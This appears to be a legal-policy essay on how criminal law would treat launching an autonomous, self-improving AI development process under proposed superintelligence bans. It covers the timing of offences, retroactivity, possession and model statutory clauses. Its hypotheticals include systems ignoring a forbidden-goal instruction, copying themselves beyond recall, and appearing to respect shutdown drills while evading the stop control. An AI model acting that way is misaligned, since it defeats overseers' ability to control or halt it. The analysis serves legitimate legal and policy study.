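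The choice also affects people who join late. Suppose a technician learns in July what the process is for and repairs its cooling system anyway. The technician can be an accomplice if the director's crime is still going on or will not be complete until September, but not if it was over on 1 March, because nobody can help commit a crime that is already finished.

### A letter posted to Germany

The House of Lords had to decide when a crime was complete in *Treacy v DPP* (1971). Treacy posted a letter on the Isle of Wight to a woman in West Germany, demanding money with menaces. English courts could generally try only offences committed in England, so he argued that he had made the demand in Germany, where she received it. The judges upheld his blackmail conviction by three to two.

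Lord Diplock, in the majority, thought an ordinary person would naturally say "I have made a demand" as soon as the letter was in the post, because the sender had then done everything in his power to make it. The two dissenting judges, Lord Reid and Lord Morris, thought a demand had to reach somebody. On the majority's view, Treacy would have been guilty of the full offence even if the letter had been lost on the way.

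Lord Diplock's test depends on how people use a particular phrase, so a prosecutor cannot extend it to the launch merely because the director has also done everything in his or her power by the end of 1 March. On 2 March the director could naturally say "I have started developing a superintelligence", but would be exaggerating to say "I have developed one". *Treacy* therefore supports the prosecution only if "develop" refers to an activity. If it refers to an achievement, a director who has done everything in his or her power has still only attempted it.

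The attempt may last longer than the launch. In *R v Baxter* (1971), a man in Northern Ireland posted false claims to football pools companies in Liverpool. He argued that any attempt had taken place in Northern Ireland, outside the English courts' jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal held that he was still attempting the fraud when the letters arrived in England, because he had arranged for the post to carry them there. By that reasoning, the director is still attempting to develop a superintelligence in July, through machines the director set to work. But *Baxter* was about where an attempt happens, and a court might be more cautious about using it to decide which law applies.

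### When does a killing happen?

Philosophers have a similar problem about when a killing happens. A gunman shoots a man on Monday, and the man dies on Friday. Saying that the gunman killed him on Monday seems wrong, because the victim was still alive on Tuesday. Saying that he killed him on Friday also seems wrong, because by then the gunman may be asleep or dead.

Donald Davidson defended the earlier date, that of the act, in *The Individuation of Events* (1969). In his example, somebody poisons a spaceship's water tank before it leaves Earth, and the traveller drinks the water on reaching Mars and dies. Davidson held that killing the traveller is the same event as pouring the poison, described by its effect. On this view, the poisoner has killed the traveller long before the traveller dies. That may sound absurd only because it calls the act a killing before the death has occurred. Similarly,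 a president's birth happens on one day, but nobody can truthfully call it the birth of a president until decades later.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Time of a Killing* (1971) rejects the view that a killing is just the shooting. Suppose a man is shot on Monday and dies on Friday. On that view the killing is over on Monday, so he can talk to his doctors on Tuesday after somebody has killed him. Thomson went on to develop a view on which the killing is a larger event that includes both the shooting and the death, and so lasts from Monday to Friday. The drawback of this view is that a gunman who dies on Wednesday is still partway through killing someone.

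On Davidson's view, the director's development of the superintelligence is the same act as the launch, so it happened on 1 March, although nobody could describe the launch that way until September. On Thomson's view, the development lasted from March to September. Thomson's answer seems more natural here than in the shooting, because the design, training and testing that people ordinarily call development go on all summer, whereas nobody does any more killing between Monday and Friday.

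The law can date a crime differently for different purposes, so lawyers do not have to choose between the launch and the arrival of superintelligence. The German Criminal Code does this explicitly. Under section 8, a person commits an offence when they acted or should have acted, regardless of when the result occurs. Under section 78a, if the result is part of the offence and comes later, the limitation period starts only with the result. If the offence required superintelligence as a result, and a system launched in March reached it in September, a German court could apply the law in force in March but start the limitation period in September. Section 9 similarly accepts both the place of the act and the place of the result as the place of the offence.

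### A ban that takes effect on 15 June

Suppose that the launch on 1 March was lawful because no ban existed. From 1 June, nobody can halt the process. On 15 June, a ban takes effect that makes developing a superintelligence a crime, and one appears on 1 September. The table gives the director's likely position.

| Reading of "develop" | When the offence happens | Does the new ban cover the director? | When a limitation period starts |
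|---|---|---|---|
| An activity that ends with the launch | 1 March | No | 1 March |
| An activity that continues while the process runs | Every day from 1 March | Probably not, if the director can no longer do anything about it | When the activity ends |
| An achievement | Complete on 1 September | Probably not | 1 September |

In Germany, a prosecutor cannot use the achievement reading to argue that a conviction would not be retroactive. Under that reading, the offence was not complete until 1 September, 11 weeks after the ban took effect, but Section 8 dates it to 1 March, when the director acted.

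The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, including those that punish an act that was "innocent when done", as Justice Samuel Chase put it in *Calder v. Bull* (1798). American courts have applied the rule to crimes where the law changed between the act and its result. In *State v. Detter* (1979), a North Carolina woman had poisoned her husband before a new death penalty law took effect, and he died afterwards. The state's supreme court held that the date of the poisoning decided which law applied and set aside her death sentence. The director has a stronger case for protection than she did, because poisoning her husband was already a crime under the old law, while launching the process broke no law.

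The reason for the rule supports the same conclusion. A law can influence people only while they still have a choice to make, and a ban that takes effect on 15 June comes two weeks after the director's last chance to affect the process.

The prosecutor might get round this with the doctrine of innocent agency, which would treat a training run in July, after the ban took effect, as the director's own conduct. But a court would probably look at what the director personally did, because it would be odd for a constitutional protection to depend on whether the court called the AI systems innocent agents or tools. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in the UK, also forbids punishment for an act or omission that was not an offence at the time.

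Continuing offences are a kind of exception. *Chicago & Alton Railroad v. Tranbarger* (1915) concerned a Missouri law requiring railways to put drainage openings through their embankments. A railway that had built its embankment years earlier argued that the law punished it retroactively. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the penalty was for maintaining the embankment without openings after the law took effect. A prosecutor could make the same argument against a company that keeps a launched process running after 15 June.

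The railway could still dig the openings, but the director can no longer stop the process. The man with the prisoner in his cellar would be in a similar position to the director if he had thrown away the only key before false imprisonment became a crime, and nobody could break down the door. Punishing him for the days after the law changed would really be punishing him for locking the door. If the ban had taken effect on 15 May instead, the director would have had 17 days to use the stop control. A legislature could fairly punish a failure to use it if the director had a legal duty to act. Section 8 would also date the offence to the days when the director should have acted.

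The company may be easier to hold liable than the director. By 15 June it might be unable to stop the process with a command but still be paying for electricity and replacing failed chips. If it could withhold the electricity and new chips, *Tranbarger* would help the prosecution, even if doing so would only slow the process.

Conspiracy is the most familiar continuing offence. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a member of a conspiracy keeps committing the crime until the conspiracy ends or the member withdraws, even if he does nothing in the meantime. Suppose the director had planned the launch with two colleagues. Prosecutors could argue that their agreement became criminal on 15 June and that they should have abandoned it. Even without a stop control, a person can withdraw by telling the others or the police. But by then the three had no work left to agree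 on, and the general federal conspiracy statute requires at least one of them to do something to further the plan, while a launched process is designed to continue without anyone doing anything.

These rules could encourage companies to launch early, because legislation gives plenty of warning. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the UK private member's bill on superintelligence months before its second reading, scheduled for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* did not expect it to progress much further. If a bill had a better chance of passing, a company could launch before it took effect. The company would be safest from prosecution if it had also lost the ability to stop the process by then, which is the outcome the legislature would least want. The immediate pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would leave companies less time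 to launch after enactment, but they could still launch during the months of debate before it.

The law can also change in the developer's favour. A company that launched during the US bill's temporary pause on advanced AI might argue, once the pause had ended, that its conduct had become lawful. But under 1 U.S.C. 109, the expiry of a temporary federal statute does not normally cancel penalties incurred while it was in force. The German code has a similar rule.

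### Time limits and fines

Federal prosecutors in the United States usually have five years from the completion of a crime to bring charges. Whether that period starts at the launch or when superintelligence exists hardly matters if the process takes six months, but it could decide the case if the process is slow and secret. Suppose a launched process takes six years to produce a superintelligence. If the crime was complete and over at the launch, the time limit expires a year before the superintelligence exists, and the director can no longer be prosecuted for that crime. An attempt charge would face the same difficulty unless a court used the reasoning in *Baxter* to hold that the attempt was still going on.

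Treating development as a continuing offence would solve the problem, but American courts are reluctant to do this without clear wording. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), Toussie had failed to register for military conscription when he turned 18 in 1959, and prosecutors charged him in 1967. They argued that he had committed the offence every day since. The Supreme Court held that an offence is continuing only if the statute's explicit wording requires it, or if the nature of the crime means Congress must have intended it. Toussie's offence had been complete in 1959, so the charge came too late. A clause like the one in ControlAI's draft would probably be explicit enough. Prosecutors in England have less need of such a clause, because serious offences there have no general time limit.

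The common law used to limit the time between an act and its result. A death more than a year and a day after the blow could not be murder, partly because its cause was so hard to prove. Parliament abolished the rule in 1996, when medicine could keep injured people alive for much longer and better trace the cause of death. Prosecutors still need the Attorney General's consent if the victim died more than three years after the injury. A legislature worried about prosecuting developers for very old launches could require the same consent, which would put a check on late cases without barring them.

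The date of the offence can also change the maximum fine. ControlAI would base the 10% maximum on the company's turnover in the business year before the offence. Suppose a company with a turnover of £10 billion in 2026 and £30 billion in 2027 launches a process in November 2027, and a superintelligence appears in May 2028. The maximum is £1 billion if the offence took place in 2027 and £3 billion if it took place in 2028. The draft's rule on continuing offences would probably let prosecutors choose the later year, but only if the company was still engaging in the activity then.

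### Possession as a fallback

A ban on possession avoids many of these problems, because possession requires no new act and no date of completion. The ban can also apply to things that people acquired lawfully. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man in Georgia had bought alcohol for his own use before the state made possessing it a crime. The US Supreme Court found no retroactive punishment, because the penalty was for keeping the alcohol after the law changed. Similarly, a possession offence that took effect on 15 June could cover a developer who had done nothing since 1 March.

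The precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would allow such a charge, but it would also cover companies that had never launched anything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, leading AI companies would all possess illegal systems on the day the bill took effect. A prosecutor could easily charge the director, but could bring the same charge against a competitor who had left a similar model idle on a disk.

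Possession also requires control. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), a case about a convicted man's guns, the US Supreme Court explained that a person can possess something without physically holding it if he still has the power and the intent to control it. If the process has copied itself to servers around the world and nobody can recall it, the director has no such power.

A company may not possess a system even if it runs on the company's own machines. In *R v Porter* (2006), a man had deleted illegal images from his computer, but they remained on the hard disk, where only specialist software could recover them. The Court of Appeal held that somebody who cannot retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it, even if he owns the disk and keeps it at home. A company whose staff can no longer access the launched systems could make the same argument. The prosecution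 might reply that Porter's images did nothing, whereas the company's machines and electricity are keeping the systems running. This reply is stronger if the company can still cut off the power, but then it would not have entirely lost control.

Software that escapes usually leaves a copy behind. The company may have saved versions of generations 1 to 12 on disks it fully controls, and if any of them can automate AI research, possessing it after 15 June would break the precursor ban. Possession is probably the most reliable charge after an escape. It would not cover the superintelligence itself if that first existed on someone else's servers, because the company would never have possessed it.

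The director could avoid even this charge by resigning before 15 June and giving up access to the files. A colleague who stayed to try to contain the process could be guilty of possession even though the person who launched it was not. The company would also have a reason to delete the saved versions quickly. Deleting them would reduce the risk of theft but destroy the best evidence of what the process was doing. It could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to preserve model weights after certain incidents. If both bills became law, Congress would have to say which duty came first.

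Governments may care more about getting rid of the system than about convicting anyone. Under ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts a developer must order the model weights, code and hardware connected with the offence to be forfeited and then destroyed, unless they are needed for evidence or investigation. Because this requires a conviction, the court could not order it if the launch came before the ban. Sanders and Casar would instead have the new federal department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though the department would have to find every copy. The rule against retroactive punishment would not normally prevent this, because destroying a dangerous system is not in itself a punishment for launching it.

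## Is there a gap in the law, and what wording would close it?

The argument that the law has no category for a launched process works better for a more careful version of Cole, who wanted the most capable lawful system. A good defence lawyer would not make it for Ames, who wanted a superintelligence. Suppose Cole's company had tested the process for months, its experts had put the chance of a superintelligence at 1 in 10,000, and one appeared on 1 September anyway.

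On that day no human is doing anything culpable, and Cole may be asleep. The systems that did the work are not legal persons, so Cole has no perpetrator to assist, and there is no innocent human whose conduct the law could treat as his. No human chose the design either, since generation 39 designed generation 40. Courts have dealt with some of these facts before. A bomber who acts alone may be asleep when the bomb goes off, but he chose the bomb. The mother in *Michael* did not choose the boy who gave her baby the laudanum, but a human gave it, and she had chosen the poison. The defence would say that no earlier case gives a court so little human conduct on which to base liability.

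In its 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission for England and Wales warned of liability gaps, in which an AI system causes harm but no human or company is liable. It also raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, a radical step that might let developers use their systems to avoid liability. The Commission recommended no reforms, so its paper is a reason to look for gaps, but it doesn't prove that a launched process falls into one.

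### Crimes with nobody to blame

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) starts with a real program called Random Darknet Shopper. Artists gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and both were shown in a Swiss gallery. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. A prosecutor could have found people to charge, such as whoever supplied the bitcoin.

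Abbott and Sarch's harder example is an imaginary program that buys necessities for college dormitories. It learns from its users that other websites are cheaper and that "necessities" can have a broad meaning, and it eventually buys Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They use the term Hard AI Crimes for such cases, in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. Sometimes nobody was culpable, and sometimes somebody may have been but tracing the machine's behaviour to them is impracticable, for instance because volunteers around the world wrote the software.

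The director in the hypothetical case fits neither description, because one known person gave one command while expecting a 30% chance of a superintelligence. The careful version of Cole fits the first. A process that thousands of people had assembled from open-source parts might fit the second, although somebody would still have had to launch it.

Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the crimes that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, over punishing the AI system itself. They think there is a coherent case for punishing the system. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, when defective procedures produce serious harm. If an AI system's behaviour is equally hard to reduce to the choices of individuals, convicting it might deter others and express public condemnation. They reject this option because it could cause conceptual confusion, harm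 innocent people connected with the system and encourage claims that AI systems should have rights.

A ban on superintelligence gives a further reason to agree with them. The punishments they mention include deactivating or reprogramming the system, but legislators would ban superintelligence largely because they doubt that humans could do either. If humans can still switch the system off, they do not need a conviction to do so.

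### Using the system as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a "structural void" in civil law. In their example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot builds other agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user's request was too general to count as copying, and the developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses.

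Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. A court would use how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then draw a graph of the causal links between developers, deployers, users and AI systems, and use it to divide the blame. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable legal fiction" because the court treats the system as an agent only to identify the human choices behind it.

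A prosecutor could use some of this against the director. The target in the launch command is evidence of what the director wanted, and if the first system had forecast that its successors would cross the statutory threshold, a jury could infer something about what the director knew. The evidence gets weaker with each generation. Generation 12 ignored the director's instruction and pursued a goal the director had forbidden, so its goal-directedness would not be a good proxy for what the director or anyone else intended.

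The proposal also comes mainly from outside criminal law. Mukherjee and Chang draw on innocent agency and corporate crime, but their five case studies are about matters such as a car collision, biased hiring and a price-fixing algorithm. A civil court can reasonably use a proxy to decide who should pay, but a criminal court has to be sure of the director's actual state of mind. Better evidence about the director also will not help if the word "develop" does not cover a launch.

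### A gap in proof is not a missing category

Much of the apparent gap is the criminal law working as intended. If a prosecutor cannot show whether a man pushed his wife off a cliff or she slipped, the problem is a lack of evidence, not a gap in the law. The same is true if the launch command and the emails leave a jury unsure whether the director wanted a superintelligence. If the careful version of Cole had no intent and took no unjustifiable risk, the law treats what happened as an accident. Abbott and Sarch would object that harm from a badly organised system can be more than an accident. In Cole's case, though, any such fault would lie in the company's procedures, and a court can convict a company.

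Three gaps remain. A court might hold that only someone who does the designing and training can "develop" a system, in which case even Ames would go free. If "develop" means succeeding in creating a superintelligence, a reckless developer commits no offence when none appears. And someone who takes over a running process, or learns only after the launch that it is heading toward superintelligence, may have no duty to stop it. A legislature can close all three gaps by changing the wording of the offences.

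Parliament dealt with a similar problem in 2001. The High Court in London had held that the statute regulating human embryos did not cover cloned ones, because it defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation. Within weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The House of Lords decided in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) that the original statute had covered cloned embryos, so there had been no gap. That was a civil challenge, and a court might read a statute more narrowly in a criminal prosecution, where someone's liberty is at stake.

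The 2001 Act is also a good precedent for criminalising a launch. The crime was complete when somebody placed the embryo in the womb. The embryo would then have grown without human direction, and a prosecutor did not have to wait for a birth or explain who had "made" the child.

### Five ways to write the offence

The table applies five possible clauses to the three endings, assuming that the director has no licence, knows what the company's systems can do and puts the chance of a superintelligence at 30%. The attribution rule is not an offence in itself, so the table applies it together with a ban on "developing" superintelligence that names an achievement.

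| Approach | Sample wording | A: police halt the process on 1 May | B: superintelligence on 1 September | C: the process stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised start | *No person may start, without a licence, a large-scale process that he or she knows can train successor AI systems without further human approval.* | Completed crime on 1 March | Completed crime on 1 March | Completed crime on 1 March |
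| Precursor ban | *No person may knowingly possess or run an AI system that can design, train and test a more capable successor without human help.* | Completed crime, probably before 1 March | Completed crime, probably before 1 March | Completed crime, if the system really had that ability |
| Attribution rule | *A person who starts an automated process counts as developing any AI system that the process develops.* | Attempt, if the director wanted a superintelligence | Completed crime on 1 September, if the director had the required state of mind | Attempt, if the director wanted a superintelligence |
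| Stop-control duty | *A person in charge of an automated AI development process must not let it run when no human can halt it.* | No completed crime; attempt is arguable | Completed crime on 1 June | Completed crime, if the process was still running on 1 June |
| Reckless risk | *No person may recklessly do anything that creates a substantial risk of bringing a superintelligence into existence.* | Completed crime on 1 March | Completed crime on 1 March | Completed crime, unless there was never a real risk |

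A ban on unauthorised starts would be the easiest offence to prove, because a prosecutor would not need to show what the director hoped for, who did the design work or what caused the result. SB 3444, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, already uses similar language, defining a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one. The bill has a different purpose, which is to limit developers' liability for serious harm, but "initiated" describes the director's act on 1 March much better than "developed" does.

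The clause's main weakness is that companies could design around it. If an employee clicked "approve" every Monday without reading anything, the process would count as one that needs human approval. The statute could say that an approval counts only if the person had the information and the time to refuse it, although that would bring back arguments about evidence. A company could also split one large process into many small ones, so the threshold should apply to their combined computing power. The clause also would not cover the director who asked for better computer chips and whose system started building successors unprompted, because that director did not knowingly start such a process.

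The precursor ban has a different problem, because a company can break it without launching anything. The sample wording is narrower than the US bill's and would probably not cover today's systems, judging by Anthropic's finding that none of the work it measured ran without human involvement. But a company may not know what its model can do until it runs the test. Government evaluators would also possess the model while testing it, so they would need an exemption. Ability also depends on equipment, since the same model might complete a development cycle in a data centre but be unable to start one on a laptop.

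The UK bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September uses "precursor" differently, to mean resources or inputs that could go into developing superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Inputs are a fairer basis for a criminal offence because a company knows how many chips it owns without testing anything. But nearly all inputs have lawful uses, so a court could infer little from possession, and the practical work would fall to a regulator.

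An attribution rule would rule out the defence that only the AI systems did any developing. A defendant might support that defence by quoting Sobel, who told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool for people to use, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1993), English judges may consult a clear statement by a bill's promoter if the statute is ambiguous. The remark would not help the defendant much, because Sobel was describing the finished superintelligence and not the systems that build it, and an attribution rule would make the remark irrelevant.

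The rule needs limits, or a prosecutor might argue that a director is responsible for what a thief does with a stolen copy of the process. Because the rule treats a training run in July as the director's own development work, it should also specify that the director's state of mind at the launch is what matters. A broader verb might achieve the same result more simply. US law forbids anyone to "participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, and a person who starts a development process surely participates in it. The sponsors of the US bill themselves compare its maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

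Parliament chose not to treat a self-driving car's conduct as anyone's driving offence. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself. A regulator oversees the company behind the system, and the company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information. This approach suits a technology that people want to use even though it will sometimes fail, but it suits a banned technology less well because a regulator's fine would come too late.

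A stop-control duty would apply to whoever is in charge at the time, including a manager who takes over the process in April. Drafters could copy the technical part from the AI Kill Switch Act. Making it a crime to breach the duty would also help in ending A. Nobody has breached it by 1 May, but the director knew on 1 March that the control would lapse on 1 June and expected the process to be running then. A prosecutor could argue that this was an attempt to run an uncontrolled process. The argument would work even against Bell, who only wanted chips, because the loss of control was certain, while the chance of a superintelligence was 30%.

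A duty to keep a stop control does not oblige anyone to use it, so the clause would also need a duty to halt the process once a defined warning sign appears. Neither duty would help if a system learned to evade the control while appearing to respect it. Regular shutdown drills would make that less likely, though a capable system might comply in drills but evade the control at other times.

The crime of recklessly creating the risk is aimed at Bell, Cole and Dunn, none of whom is guilty of attempt at 30%. It would completely close the second of the three gaps in ending A. In ending C it is weaker than attempt, because if experts showed that the design could never have worked, Ames would still be guilty of attempt, but a reckless developer might have created no risk and so might not be guilty of this crime.

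The clause is also very broad. A chip manufacturer, a professor who publishes a better training method and an investor all make superintelligence a little more likely. Requiring a substantial risk excludes most of them, and limiting the offence to people who start or run a development process would exclude nearly all the rest. An American defendant would also argue that nobody can tell in advance what counts as substantial. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague because judges had to estimate the risk posed by an imaginary typical version of a crime. But the Court accepted that a jury can apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. The clause would probably survive such a challenge, although two juries might disagree about whether a 2% chance is substantial.

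A legislature worried mainly about launches would do best to combine the licensing offence with the stop-control duty. The licensing offence would be complete on 1 March, whatever the director wanted, so police could act then. The stop-control duty would cover people who become involved later. Intent to build a superintelligence, or extreme recklessness about building one, could then increase the sentence, so that someone who only made a paperwork error would not face 20 years in prison.

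### Casar's "skinny bill"

US politicians are discussing a narrower law than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate of how much AI research had sped up at Anthropic, Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Later that month, Reason reports, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. He said the limit would last until people had better control of the situation. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Bernie Sanders.

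Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced plans for a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, in September. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as one part of comprehensive legislation on the AI industry.

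Casar's answer on the podcast is a problem because the existing bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement and relies instead on a list of precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that this would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. He accepts that it is debatable whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But "automate" has no such qualifier, so by the sponsors' own description of current models, the ban would cover systems already in use.

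The sponsors argue that waiting for harm would itself be reckless. Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than humans "could act independently of human control", and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. In the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, one of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If a superintelligence could escape human control, a law that applied only after the damage would protect nobody. The same reasoning supports banning precursors, because prosecutors need an offense to charge before the superintelligence exists.

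Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen directly. In late November, Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari renewed their calls for action after Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Ansari said action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Urgency is a reason to pass a law soon, but it does not address Schlangen's complaint about an undefined term.

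The press release of 23 September partly answers the complaint about existing systems. In it, Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". So the sponsors may well mean to stop some work that companies are doing today, in which case Schlangen's objection is to the policy, not to a drafting mistake. But "instead of humans" is much narrower than the bill's "automate or greatly accelerate". A system that doubles a company's pace while people approve every step accelerates research without replacing them. If Casar wants to ban only systems that replace people, the wording in the press release is better than the wording in the bill.

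A narrow or temporary law might also win over some critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for an AI agency, opposed the version that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September because its ban was permanent and unilateral. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) was open to a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years. The UK government will not support Sobel's bill but has not ruled out narrower measures against risks to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

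The skinny bill has no published text, so its effect depends on choices Casar has yet to make. If he copies the existing precursor clause, he will keep the part of the larger bill that Schlangen criticises most. If he bans only AI development that continues without human approval, companies can keep using AI systems as they do now, and the director in the hypothetical case commits the offence on 1 March. The hardest part to draft would then be the definition of approval, because a company could stay within the law by having one employee approve everything.
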